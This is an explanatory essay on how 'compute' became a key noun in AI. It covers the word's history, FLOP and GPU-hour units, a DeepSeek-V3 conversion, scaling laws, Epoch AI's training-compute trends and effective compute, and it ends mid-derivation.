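# "Compute" as a noun: how computing power became the main variable in discussion of AI

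## What the noun "compute" means and how it is counted

In artificial intelligence (AI), "compute" is a noun for computing resources. Companies buy compute, researchers report how much compute a model took to build, and some laws apply only to models that took more than a certain amount. It is a mass noun, like "water" or "electricity", so a laboratory can have more compute but not "three computes". The word spread because researchers found that they could predict a good deal about a model's performance from the amount of calculation used to build it, and forecasters, investors and regulators began to reason in terms of that amount.

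A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs examples through the formula, measures the error, slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Language models read and write text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, so it makes sense to count these operations. By convention, the count for training covers only the final run. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI governance, noted in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) that developers also make trial runs beforehand, so the total for a model can be quite different.

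"Compute" can mean an amount of work, the number of operations a computer performs to finish a job; a speed, the number of operations a machine performs each second; or hardware, the chips and often whatever keeps them running. Heim gives the first two senses together and compares an amount of work to a distance. Ten million operations are like a fixed length of road, and the travel time depends on the vehicle. Vipra and Myers West (2023) use the hardware sense in *Computational Power and AI*, a primer from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the big technology companies. They often use the word more broadly, for a "stack" of chips, software, cabling, servers and cooling equipment.

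### From "beyond compute" to the cloud

The noun "compute" is older than the verb, though people who dislike the noun tend to assume it was recently made from the verb. *computer / compute* (2025), an entry on the etymology site Wordorigins, derives the noun from the Latin *computus*, the reckoning of church feast days, and dates it in English to about a century before the verb, which appears in a poem of 1579. For a long time "a compute" meant a calculation. One member of the Straight Dope message board copied out the Oxford English Dictionary's examples in a thread called *Strange usage of 'compute' in IT context*. They run from 1413 to 1857, and the last is about a scholar whose obligations to a colleague's learning were "beyond compute". By 1913 Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary marked the noun as rare.

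That old noun meant a calculation or its result, not something that could be bought. It is harder to establish when the resource sense began. Members of the Straight Dope thread recalled that engineers had spoken for decades of a "compute server", a machine on a local network whose fast processor and ample memory the other machines could use. Supercomputer engineers use the similar phrase "compute node". But these recollections are undated, and in both phrases "compute" only modifies another noun. Engineers probably used the word before it reached a wider public, but this evidence doesn't identify a first use.

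In August 2006, Amazon put the noun "compute" in quotation marks when it launched its Elastic Compute Cloud, or EC2, a service that rents out computers over the internet. According to the launch text, which the librarian and blogger Lorcan Dempsey quoted that month in *Computing at the network level* (2006), Amazon's older service "enables storage in the cloud" and EC2 "enables “compute” in the cloud". Amazon's copywriter presumably expected the word to look odd. In *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2* (2026), Amazon's cloud division, AWS, calls EC2 its "foundational compute layer", with no quotation marks around "compute" itself.

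Customers who rented computing by the hour no longer chose a particular processor, so Amazon needed a unit that stayed the same when the machines changed. It defined an "EC2 Compute Unit" as the capacity of a 1.0–1.2 GHz Opteron or Xeon processor from 2007. The digital-humanities scholar David Berry discussed this unit in *On Compute* (2014), an early attempt to treat the noun as a concept. He distinguished compute as potential, a machine's capacity, from compute as the work the machine actually does. This is close to the later distinction between hardware or speed and operations performed.

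OpenAI brought the word into public debate about AI. Its 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" tracked the number of operations used to train notable models. A year later, the company said it was moving away from a purely nonprofit structure because it needed to spend billions on "large-scale cloud compute", as a Guardian newsletter put it. The company had thus used the word within about a year both for a number of operations and for something it planned to buy. A member of a Greek language forum posted the newsletter's phrase under the heading *compute ως ουσιαστικό* ("compute as a noun").

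Dictionaries now define the noun, but their definitions differ on what the resource includes. Merriam-Webster's *compute*, an entry in its slang section last updated in October 2025, defines it as the power or resources that a computer or program needs to function, and adds that it is "more jargon than slang". Dictionary.com's *compute* lists "processing, memory, and storage resources". Cloud companies sell compute and storage as separate products, and Amazon's 2006 text makes sense only if the two differ. AI researchers also use the narrower meaning, counting arithmetic but not disks or memory when they report a model's training compute.

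A formula in *What is Compute?* (Berry, 2024) illustrates a problem with the broad definition. It calculates "compute units" by adding up processor cores, gigabytes of memory, storage operations per second and network speed, then multiplying by hours. Eight cores, 64 gigabytes, 500 storage operations per second and 10 gigabits per second, over 24 hours, come to 13,968 units. But the formula adds quantities measured in different units, so the total depends on which units are used. Storage operations make up 86 per cent of it only because their number is large, and entering the memory in megabytes would give a very different answer. A cloud company can put a price on such a bundle, but the total means very little as a measurement, and AI researchers settled on something they could count.

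### Counting operations

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A floating-point number is stored in a form of scientific notation, with a limited number of digits and an exponent. One addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers is one FLOP. In the standard example, given by the numerical analyst Higham, multiplying two lists of *n* numbers item by item and adding up the results takes *n* multiplications and *n* − 1 additions, or 2*n* − 1 FLOP. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers (matrices) in the ordinary way repeats this *n*² times and takes about 2*n*³ FLOP. Neural networks spend most of their time on matrix multiplications, so formulas of this kind apply to them directly.

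The definition of a flop has changed once. In the 1970s and 1980s, many numerical analysts counted a multiplication, the addition that follows it, and the work of fetching and storing the numbers as a single flop. Higham dates the change to 1989, when the second edition of Golub and Van Loan's textbook *Matrix Computations* redefined the flop as one operation. Under the old definition, the matrix product takes *n*³ flops, half the current count. The old definition still has some appeal because many processors now carry out a multiply-add as one fused step. When two estimates differ by exactly a factor of two, the difference in definitions may be the reason.

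The abbreviation for computing speed is easily confused with the one for an amount of computation. By 1976, computer engineers were writing "MFLOPS" for millions of floating-point operations per second, with the S standing for "second". Writers on AI later used "FLOPs", with a small s, as a plural for an amount. *AI Essentials*, from the policy group Engine, explains both terms to lawmakers and distinguishes them by that one capital letter, but they sound the same in speech. Dictionaries also disagree. Higham found that the Oxford English Dictionary defines a FLOP as an operation *per second*, while Chambers defines a flop as an operation.

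The confusion has produced real errors. A participant in an online chat about AI reasoned that the human brain uses about 10^16 "flops", that the language model GPT-3 required about 10^23 "flops" to train, and that GPT-3 had therefore used ten million times more than the brain. The figure for the brain is a speed and the figure for GPT-3 is an amount. Dividing an amount by a speed gives a time:

10^23 FLOP ÷ 10^16 FLOP/s = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

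On these numbers, GPT-3's training took as many operations as a brain performs in about four months. The participant had then wondered why such an enormous surplus had not yet produced human-level AI, but the surplus appeared only because "per second" had been left out.

Some writers on AI therefore proposed dropping the plural s and writing FLOP for an amount and FLOP/s for a speed, as physicists write 5 m for five metres. The slash keeps the two distinct even when the capitalisation is wrong. Heim used "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed in a 2021 appendix on metrics, but later recommended the new forms. The objection is that "ten FLOP" sounds wrong when spoken, and most introductory material still uses FLOPS for speed.

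An older solution builds the time into the unit. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in one day at 10^15 FLOP/s. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this equals 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Like a kilowatt-hour, it is a rate multiplied by a time, which gives an amount.

Engineers often report GPU-hours instead of counting operations. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs many simple calculations in parallel, and one GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. The figure is easy to read off a bill, but converting it to FLOP requires knowing which chip was used and how much of its capacity was used.

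### A worked conversion: DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its language model DeepSeek-V3 for anyone to try this. DeepSeek (2024) reported that the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, because it sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. In pre-training, the long main phase of training, the model processed 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chip.

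A common rule of thumb puts the operations at six times the active parameters times the tokens. The next section explains the 6.

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The GPU-hours come to about 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Dividing the total number of operations by the chip-seconds gives an average of about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip (3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s).

Whether that is good depends on the chip's peak speed, which varies with the number format. A chip can store a number in 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits, and using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. For the H100, the H800's sister chip, NVIDIA (2023) lists 34 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 1,979 in 16-bit and 3,958 in 8-bit. According to a footnote, the last two figures assume "sparsity", a feature that NVIDIA describes as doubling the speed for networks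 with a suitable pattern of zeros. In another version of the datasheet, NVIDIA (2024) states that the figures are half as large without it. Ordinary training doesn't use sparsity, so the relevant peaks are about 989 teraFLOPS in 16-bit and 1,979 in 8-bit. Readers can easily mistake 1,979 for the ordinary 16-bit peak, because the datasheet prints it in the 16-bit row.

Utilisation is the share of the peak that a job achieves. DeepSeek's chips reached about 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak, or about 17 per cent of their 8-bit peak. Neither peak is quite the right denominator, because DeepSeek ran most of its matrix multiplications in 8-bit but kept attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others, in higher precision. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's later paper on its hardware, reports that in tests on two earlier models the 8-bit format reduced accuracy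 by less than 0.25 per cent in relative terms. The 8-bit operations were therefore nearly as useful as higher-precision ones. Each operation counts as one FLOP in either format, so a FLOP total doesn't show that the 8-bit operations took less computing time.

DeepSeek's engineers calculated a higher utilisation for their own run. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives 38.94 or 43.73 per cent of the 16-bit peak, depending on how attention is counted. Each token is compared only with earlier ones, so half of the table that compares every token with every other does no useful work. The lower figure excludes that half and the higher one includes it. Both differ from 35 per cent because they count different operations. The rule of thumb omits the attention table, and perhaps some of the extra work of training the model to predict more than one token ahead. The training time and number of tokens do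 not seem to explain the difference. The same paper reports 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, at which pace 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly what the company had reported before. On DeepSeek's own counts, the run comes to 3.7 or 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10^24. A gap of a quarter is small compared with the differences between generations of models, which reach a factor of ten or more, but it would matter to a company just below a legal limit.

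A chip can fall short of its peak speed because it can calculate only as fast as numbers reach it. Heim makes this point by dividing a computer into logic, memory and interconnect. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that each training step in this run took 19.9 seconds, and that chips sat idle for about 2 of those seconds while waiting for others to finish their part. Up to 20 of the processing blocks on each chip handled communication instead of calculating.

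The same run looks like this in the various units:

| Unit | What it measures | DeepSeek-V3 pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | operations performed | about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| petaflop/s-day | operations performed | about 38,000 |
| FLOP/s | speed achieved | about 3.4 × 10^14 per chip, 7 × 10^17 for the cluster |
| GPU-hour | time in use | 2.66 million, each yielding about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP |
| H100-equivalent | stock of chips | about 2,048 |

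The conversion can also reveal errors in the inputs. Using all 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would require each chip to have run at six times its 16-bit peak.

H100-equivalents, in the last row, express a mixed stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing capacity. The H800 matches the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so 2,048 H800s count as 2,048 H100s. The count does not reflect the cuts Nvidia made to comply with regulations, which reduced the H800's 64-bit speed and lowered the bandwidth between neighbouring chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek's engineers had to design the training around the slower links. The comparison is worse for less similar chips. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a single operation on some newer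 designs does more computation per unit of data than on a GPU, so comparing their FLOP/s figures means comparing different units of work.

### Complaints about the word, and a reply

In June 2026 the trade publication MediaPost ran an opinion piece by Dan Perry, *'Compute' Is A Jargonistic Scourge That Media Should Ban*. Perry argues that good technical language narrows meaning, while "compute" widens it. An executive who claims to have "more compute" might mean chips, energy, capital spending, cloud access, GPU-hours or time. A longer version, *“Compute” Is a Jargonistic Scourge. Ban It!*, likens the word to the euphemisms that George Orwell attacked, because it lets people talk about enormous electricity-hungry warehouses as though discussing rainfall. Perry prefers "computing power", "processing capacity" or plain "computers".

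In one of the quotations in Merriam-Webster's entry, "compute" means millions of GPUs, enough data centres and sufficient cheap electricity. Berry remarks in *What is Compute?* that technical discussions often overlook compute's power consumption.

People who run servers had defended the noun years earlier. One of them explained in the Straight Dope thread that the noun means computing as a resource like disk space or memory, fungible and finely divisible. Someone who buys a faster desktop has a more powerful computer, while a company whose rented cluster grows overnight from 300 machines to 800 has more compute, and it doesn't matter to the company which machines they are. In a later thread, *Am I the only one annoyed at the term "compute"?*, another member called this meaning "distinct and necessary" while conceding that people also misuse the word to sound modern. English speakers do need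 a mass noun for something people buy in any amount, and "computers" is a count noun.

Perry's replacement, "computing power", is no clearer. Merriam-Webster's recent press examples include two from April 2026 that use the term in different senses. In the first, a vehicle or device platform delivers 1,400 TOPS (trillions of operations per second) of computing power, which is a speed. In the second, Oracle has agreed to sell OpenAI $300 billion worth of computing power over five years, which is access to hardware for a period. "Compute" could replace "computing power" in either sentence without changing the meaning.

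So the ambiguity lies more in the subject than in the word, and giving a unit removes much of it. "The run took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP" can hardly refer to electricity. Perry's complaint applies when no unit is given, as when a company or a country "lacks compute". It may be short of chips, grid connections or money, and the speaker ought to say which, because each shortage calls for a different remedy.

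A compute figure can be wrong even when its unit is clear. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a project that tests AI-written research reports, included a claim that DeepSeek-V3 had taken "2,788M" GPU-hours. The company's figure for all of training, including pre-training, is 2.788 million, so the misplaced comma made the number a thousand times too large. At the larger figure, training on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have taken about 155 years. *DeepResearchEval* reports that an automated checker caught the error, while a human annotator marked the claim as correct.

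## Training compute in scaling laws and in Epoch AI's data

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, published "AI and Compute", which named better algorithms, more data and more compute as three drivers of progress in AI. They chose to measure compute partly because they found it "unusually quantifiable", whereas algorithms and data are hard to track. They also thought that more compute led fairly predictably to better performance, at least within many existing areas of research. They counted the operations used to train a single model because they expected that number to follow the power of the best models more closely than the speed of a chip or the size of a data centre would.

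They had two ways of estimating it, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, shows both. One way is to count the operations:

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

The 2 is there because a multiply-add is two operations, and the 3 because training also involves working backwards through the network. OpenAI's own total is slightly lower, presumably because it used less rounded inputs, and comes to 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The other way starts from the hardware. AlexNet's makers reported five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, and OpenAI assumed 33 per cent utilisation:

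2 × (1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI gives this as 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The 33 per cent was a guess from experience, so the close match is partly luck. OpenAI calculated the compute for four other systems both ways, and the two results differ by about 10 to 40 per cent, well within the factor of two or three it was aiming for.

The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012 it had doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips. Better chips explain only part of the later growth. Most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once, which their employers paid for. OpenAI also listed important results that had needed very little compute. Training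 the model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), made the historical case for compute in a short 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods based on search and learning eventually overtook those programs because such methods keep improving as computation gets cheaper. The essay covers which methods win over decades, but it doesn't estimate how much ten times more compute would improve results next year. Researchers needed scaling laws for that.

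### The factor of 6 and the scaling laws

Scaling laws for language models usually rely on the rule of thumb already applied to DeepSeek-V3:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token in the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters. It needs two calculations of the same size for each layer, which add 4 FLOP per parameter. One finds how the layer's parameters affect the error, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, uses the same one-to-two ratio of forward to backward compute.

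Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in 2020. They trained models of many sizes and measured the loss, a penalty that is small when a model assigns a high probability to the token that actually comes next. As long as nothing else held the model back, the loss followed power laws:

L ∝ N^−0.076  L ∝ D^−0.095  L ∝ C^−0.05

With the last of these, ten times more compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. The reduction is modest, but the pattern held over more than seven orders of magnitude of compute, so a developer could train small models, extrapolate from their results and decide whether a large run was worth the money.

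Kaplan's team also suggested how to divide a compute budget. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each for the same increase in compute. Their results imply roughly 20 tokens of training data per parameter. They attributed the disagreement largely to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Kaplan's team had not adjusted the learning rate schedule to the length of each run.

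DeepMind then tested its rule against its own earlier model, Gopher, by training a smaller model, Chinchilla, on far more text:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 60% | 67.5% |

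DeepMind treated the two budgets as equal. Even if the 17 per cent difference is real, Kaplan's exponent would turn it into an improvement in loss of less than 1 per cent. Hoffmann's team also fitted a formula that separates the two shortages. Researchers at Epoch AI found errors in the published constants in 2024, and their corrected version is:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two are the loss added by having too few parameters and the loss added by having too little data. For Gopher, limited size adds 0.05 and limited data adds 0.13, while for Chinchilla each adds about 0.08.

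Developers now often depart from this split on purpose, because it minimises training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model. Producing a token takes about 2N FLOP, so a smaller model needs less compute per token. On the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens and 30 per cent more training compute to reach the same loss. It would save that extra compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, which is not much for a popular service. DeepSeek-V3 had 400 training tokens per active parameter but only 22 per parameter overall, so for models of this kind the "20 tokens" rule depends on which parameters N includes.

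A more recent reason is that companies keep training models they already have. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov inferred from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published loss curves that both companies probably do this. If so, a model may pass its compute-optimal point before release, so that the version customers use is overtrained by the Chinchilla standard.

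### From a chart to a maintained dataset

OpenAI extended its chart once, to add the older systems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2021, keeps a continually updated database of models. It compiled the data for a 2022 report, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, and now runs an automated search for new models every week. Epoch AI marks 1,128 of the 3,731 models in one recent version as notable.

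Epoch AI's database includes only models that learn from data, have actually been trained, and are reliably documented. *Inclusion* lists the criteria for notability as more than 5,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million (or 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher), a million monthly users, the best result on a recognised test, or historical importance. Staff can add other models at their discretion. The database is therefore a collection of prominent models, not a sample of everything people train. It also covers the early decades thinly, with 215 models from before 2010.

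Many companies no longer disclose training compute. Epoch AI counts operations where it can and otherwise estimates compute from the hardware, much as OpenAI did. When neither is possible, it uses test scores. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to models whose compute is known, finds the compute that would match the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median across tests. To check the method, it hid the known figures one at a time and tried to recover them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

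One would expect that mistake with an unusually efficient developer, whose models score as though they had taken more compute. It may have happened on a larger scale with Anthropic. In December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models, and that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP each, in many cases far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and according to backslashN the figure includes the training that follows pre-training. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one family of these models and lowered the guess in response. He also pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could be exceptions to "most" and have used more.

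Epoch AI labels each record with its uncertainty. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within 10 and "Speculative" within about 30. At the current rate of growth, a threefold error moves a model about eight months along the trend, and a thirtyfold error moves it more than two years. The long-run trend can still hold despite errors of this size if they go in both directions, but they often make comparisons between two models with undisclosed compute unreliable.

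The reported doubling time has changed with the data. The 2022 report found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, much slower than OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months. For the period OpenAI studied, however, the report found a doubling time of 3.7 months, so the two analyses nearly agree about those years. OpenAI's chart ended with AlphaGo Zero, which used so much compute that no system in the later dataset exceeded it until August 2021.

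In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that training compute had grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate covers only language models that were among the five largest when released. Its 90 per cent confidence interval is a factor of 4 to 6 a year. The low end is equivalent to doubling every six months, so the drop in doubling time from 6 months to 5.2 is weak evidence of acceleration.

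The size of the largest known training run is less certain than the trend. In September 2026 Epoch AI still named xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A month later the New York Times put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27, as relayed in Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026). That would make it the largest run with a published estimate, with about twice the compute of Grok 4. But Epoch AI had already estimated 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3, released in February 2025. On these numbers the record grew only about twofold in twenty months, while growth of 5 times a year would have raised it nearly fifteenfold. Either the very largest runs have grown more slowly than the trend, or companies have made larger ones without publishing the figures.

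### What the final run leaves out

These estimates cover only the training of the model itself. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared spending on that training with companies' other R&D compute spending. Final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

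Denain and Wu converted FLOP into dollars by dividing each model's operations by what a chip achieves in an hour and multiplying by an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The ranges are wide, and a single video model whose compute they had to guess makes up about 40 per cent of MiniMax's training total. The percentages are shares of spending. The final run's share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often and so get fewer operations per dollar.

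The compute used in final training runs and total R&D compute can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's final run took less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The final run is a better guide to what a competitor would have to spend to copy a model, since one that already knows what works can skip much of the exploration. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and similar figures from other companies would make these estimates depend much less on stock-market filings.

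### From more compute to more capable models

Many readers took "AI and Compute" as a sign that very capable AI was closer than they had thought, but Ben Garfinkel pointed out in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the data support the opposite reading just as easily. People already knew how much AI had improved since 2012, so if compute had doubled 18 times in that period, rather than the two or three times Moore's law would suggest, each doubling had produced much less progress than they had assumed. Growth that fast was also less likely to last. Garfinkel noted that people usually treat a rapid rise in inputs to other sciences as bad news about future progress, and that anyone who treats AI differently should give a reason.

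Garfinkel was right that the growth could not last. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, had calculated that at the 2018 pace a single experiment would cost $200 billion, 1 per cent of US GDP, within five or six years. Tenfold growth every year from AlphaGo Zero would have led to runs of more than 10^32 FLOP by late 2026, about 100,000 times the largest known run. Even at today's slower pace, Epoch AI finds that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, because the computing power a dollar buys increases by only about half each year. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects that source of growth to run out around 2027, because starting later with better chips and methods is more effective than training for more than about nine months.

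Garfinkel also expected progress to slow along with compute, but progress has not slowed. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. There was no matching jump in training compute, so growth in compute cannot simply be converted into growth in capability.

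Sara Hooker, who formerly led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticises that conversion in the essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, and cites small new models that outperform much larger old ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperforms the previous year's Falcon 180B. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters, but the difference in training compute is smaller. Llama trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by the 6ND rule Falcon used only about five times as much compute.

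A scaling law describes what happens when a developer changes only the scale and keeps the method and data the same. Under those conditions, the predictions have been good. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and DeepMind chose Chinchilla's size from its fitted curves before training the model. Llama 3 and Falcon differ in method and data as well as scale, so comparing them doesn't test a scaling law. The comparison does show why it is a mistake to rank models from different years by FLOP alone.

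Across models from many developers, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute above 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*. Newer models also score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. Epoch AI warns that compute estimates derived from test scores would make the correlation partly circular, so this sort of analysis has to exclude them.

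In 2025 the largest models seemed to support Hooker. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) said that Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were not qualitatively much better than models trained with far less compute. It added that OpenAI had probably not given GPT-4.5 effective reinforcement learning. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements other companies had made. In both cases the extra compute may have helped, but weaker methods may have hidden the benefit.

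In late 2026 the companies started to publish loss, which is what scaling laws predict. OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Steady growth in compute would not cause that acceleration. Either OpenAI's runs suddenly became much larger or its methods improved, and the loss curve alone doesn't show which. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred loss to "just compute" as a measure because much of the recent speed-up seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

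Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve in December. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is still useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. The effect of that later training can be large. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

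## Effective compute and inference compute

Newer models often outscore older ones that took the same training compute, so forecasters wanted a way to count better methods as though they were extra operations. Effective compute does this:

effective compute = training compute × compute-efficiency gain

The compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms or data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and the methods of a year earlier would have needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP to produce an equally good one. The gain is 3, and the model's effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP relative to the earlier methods. The figure would be larger relative to an older baseline, so an effective-compute number means little without a stated baseline.

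### Estimates of the yearly gain

In 2020, Danny Hernandez, who had co-written "AI and Compute", and Tom Brown published an early estimate of how much the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had fallen. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

Forecasters built such gains into their models of when AI might match human abilities. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model of 2020 estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that did so, and when a developer could afford it. Cotra lowered the assumed gain from better algorithms, partly because researchers may improve fastest at whatever they can easily measure. The model's median date for such an AI was around 2050. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites the blogger Scott Alexander's view that this date may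 have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated the gain.

Effective compute is the central quantity in Tom Davidson's later model, presented in the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, where it determines what share of the economy's tasks AI can automate. Over the previous decade, training compute had grown about 4× a year and algorithms had improved about 2.5× a year, so effective compute had grown about 10× a year. Davidson's median guess was that going from AI that can automate 20 per cent of tasks to AI that can automate all of them would require about 3,000 times more effective compute. If effective compute grew 20× a year, this would take about three years. It would take half a year with more aggressive inputs and 16 years with more conservative ones. Davidson acknowledges that the model ignores data and assumes that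 capability depends only on training compute and the quality of algorithms.

In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated the yearly gain in effective compute from better methods for language models by fitting a formula for compute, performance and time to hundreds of models. They got about 3× a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5× to 64× on updated data. The formula assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Ho now calls this assumption "clearly false" and accepts that the true rate of progress could therefore be up to nine times slower than estimated.

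Other researchers pick a level of capability and plot the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) did this for models released from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed fell by a median of 16× a year across capability levels, and by 60× a year in an average that gave some levels more weight. The method is sensitive to single models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If compute fell fivefold every month, it would fall by 5^12, or 244 million times, in a year.

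Multiplying any of these gains by the growth in training compute, about 5× a year, gives the growth in effective compute:

| Basis of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 8.5× |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 15× |
| Matching existing language models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 80× to 300× |
| Ho's best guess in 2026, including post-training | 10× (2× to 50×) | 50× (10× to 250×) |

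Ho's range is an 80 per cent credible interval, and Ho says the guess might change from day to day. Because the uncertainty compounds, effective compute after two years would be 100 times larger at the low end and 62,500 times larger at the high end. Almost all of that spread comes from the efficiency gain, since the growth in training compute is much less uncertain.

### When one multiplier is not enough

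The definition works best if a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Suppose an old and a new method follow different scaling laws, where L is the loss above the lowest level that any amount of training could reach:

old method: L = a₁C^(−b₁)  new method: L = a₂C^(−b₂)

If the old method uses C FLOP, the new one reaches the same loss with C/G FLOP. Setting the two losses equal gives the gain, G:

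G = (a₁/a₂)^(1/b₂) × C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

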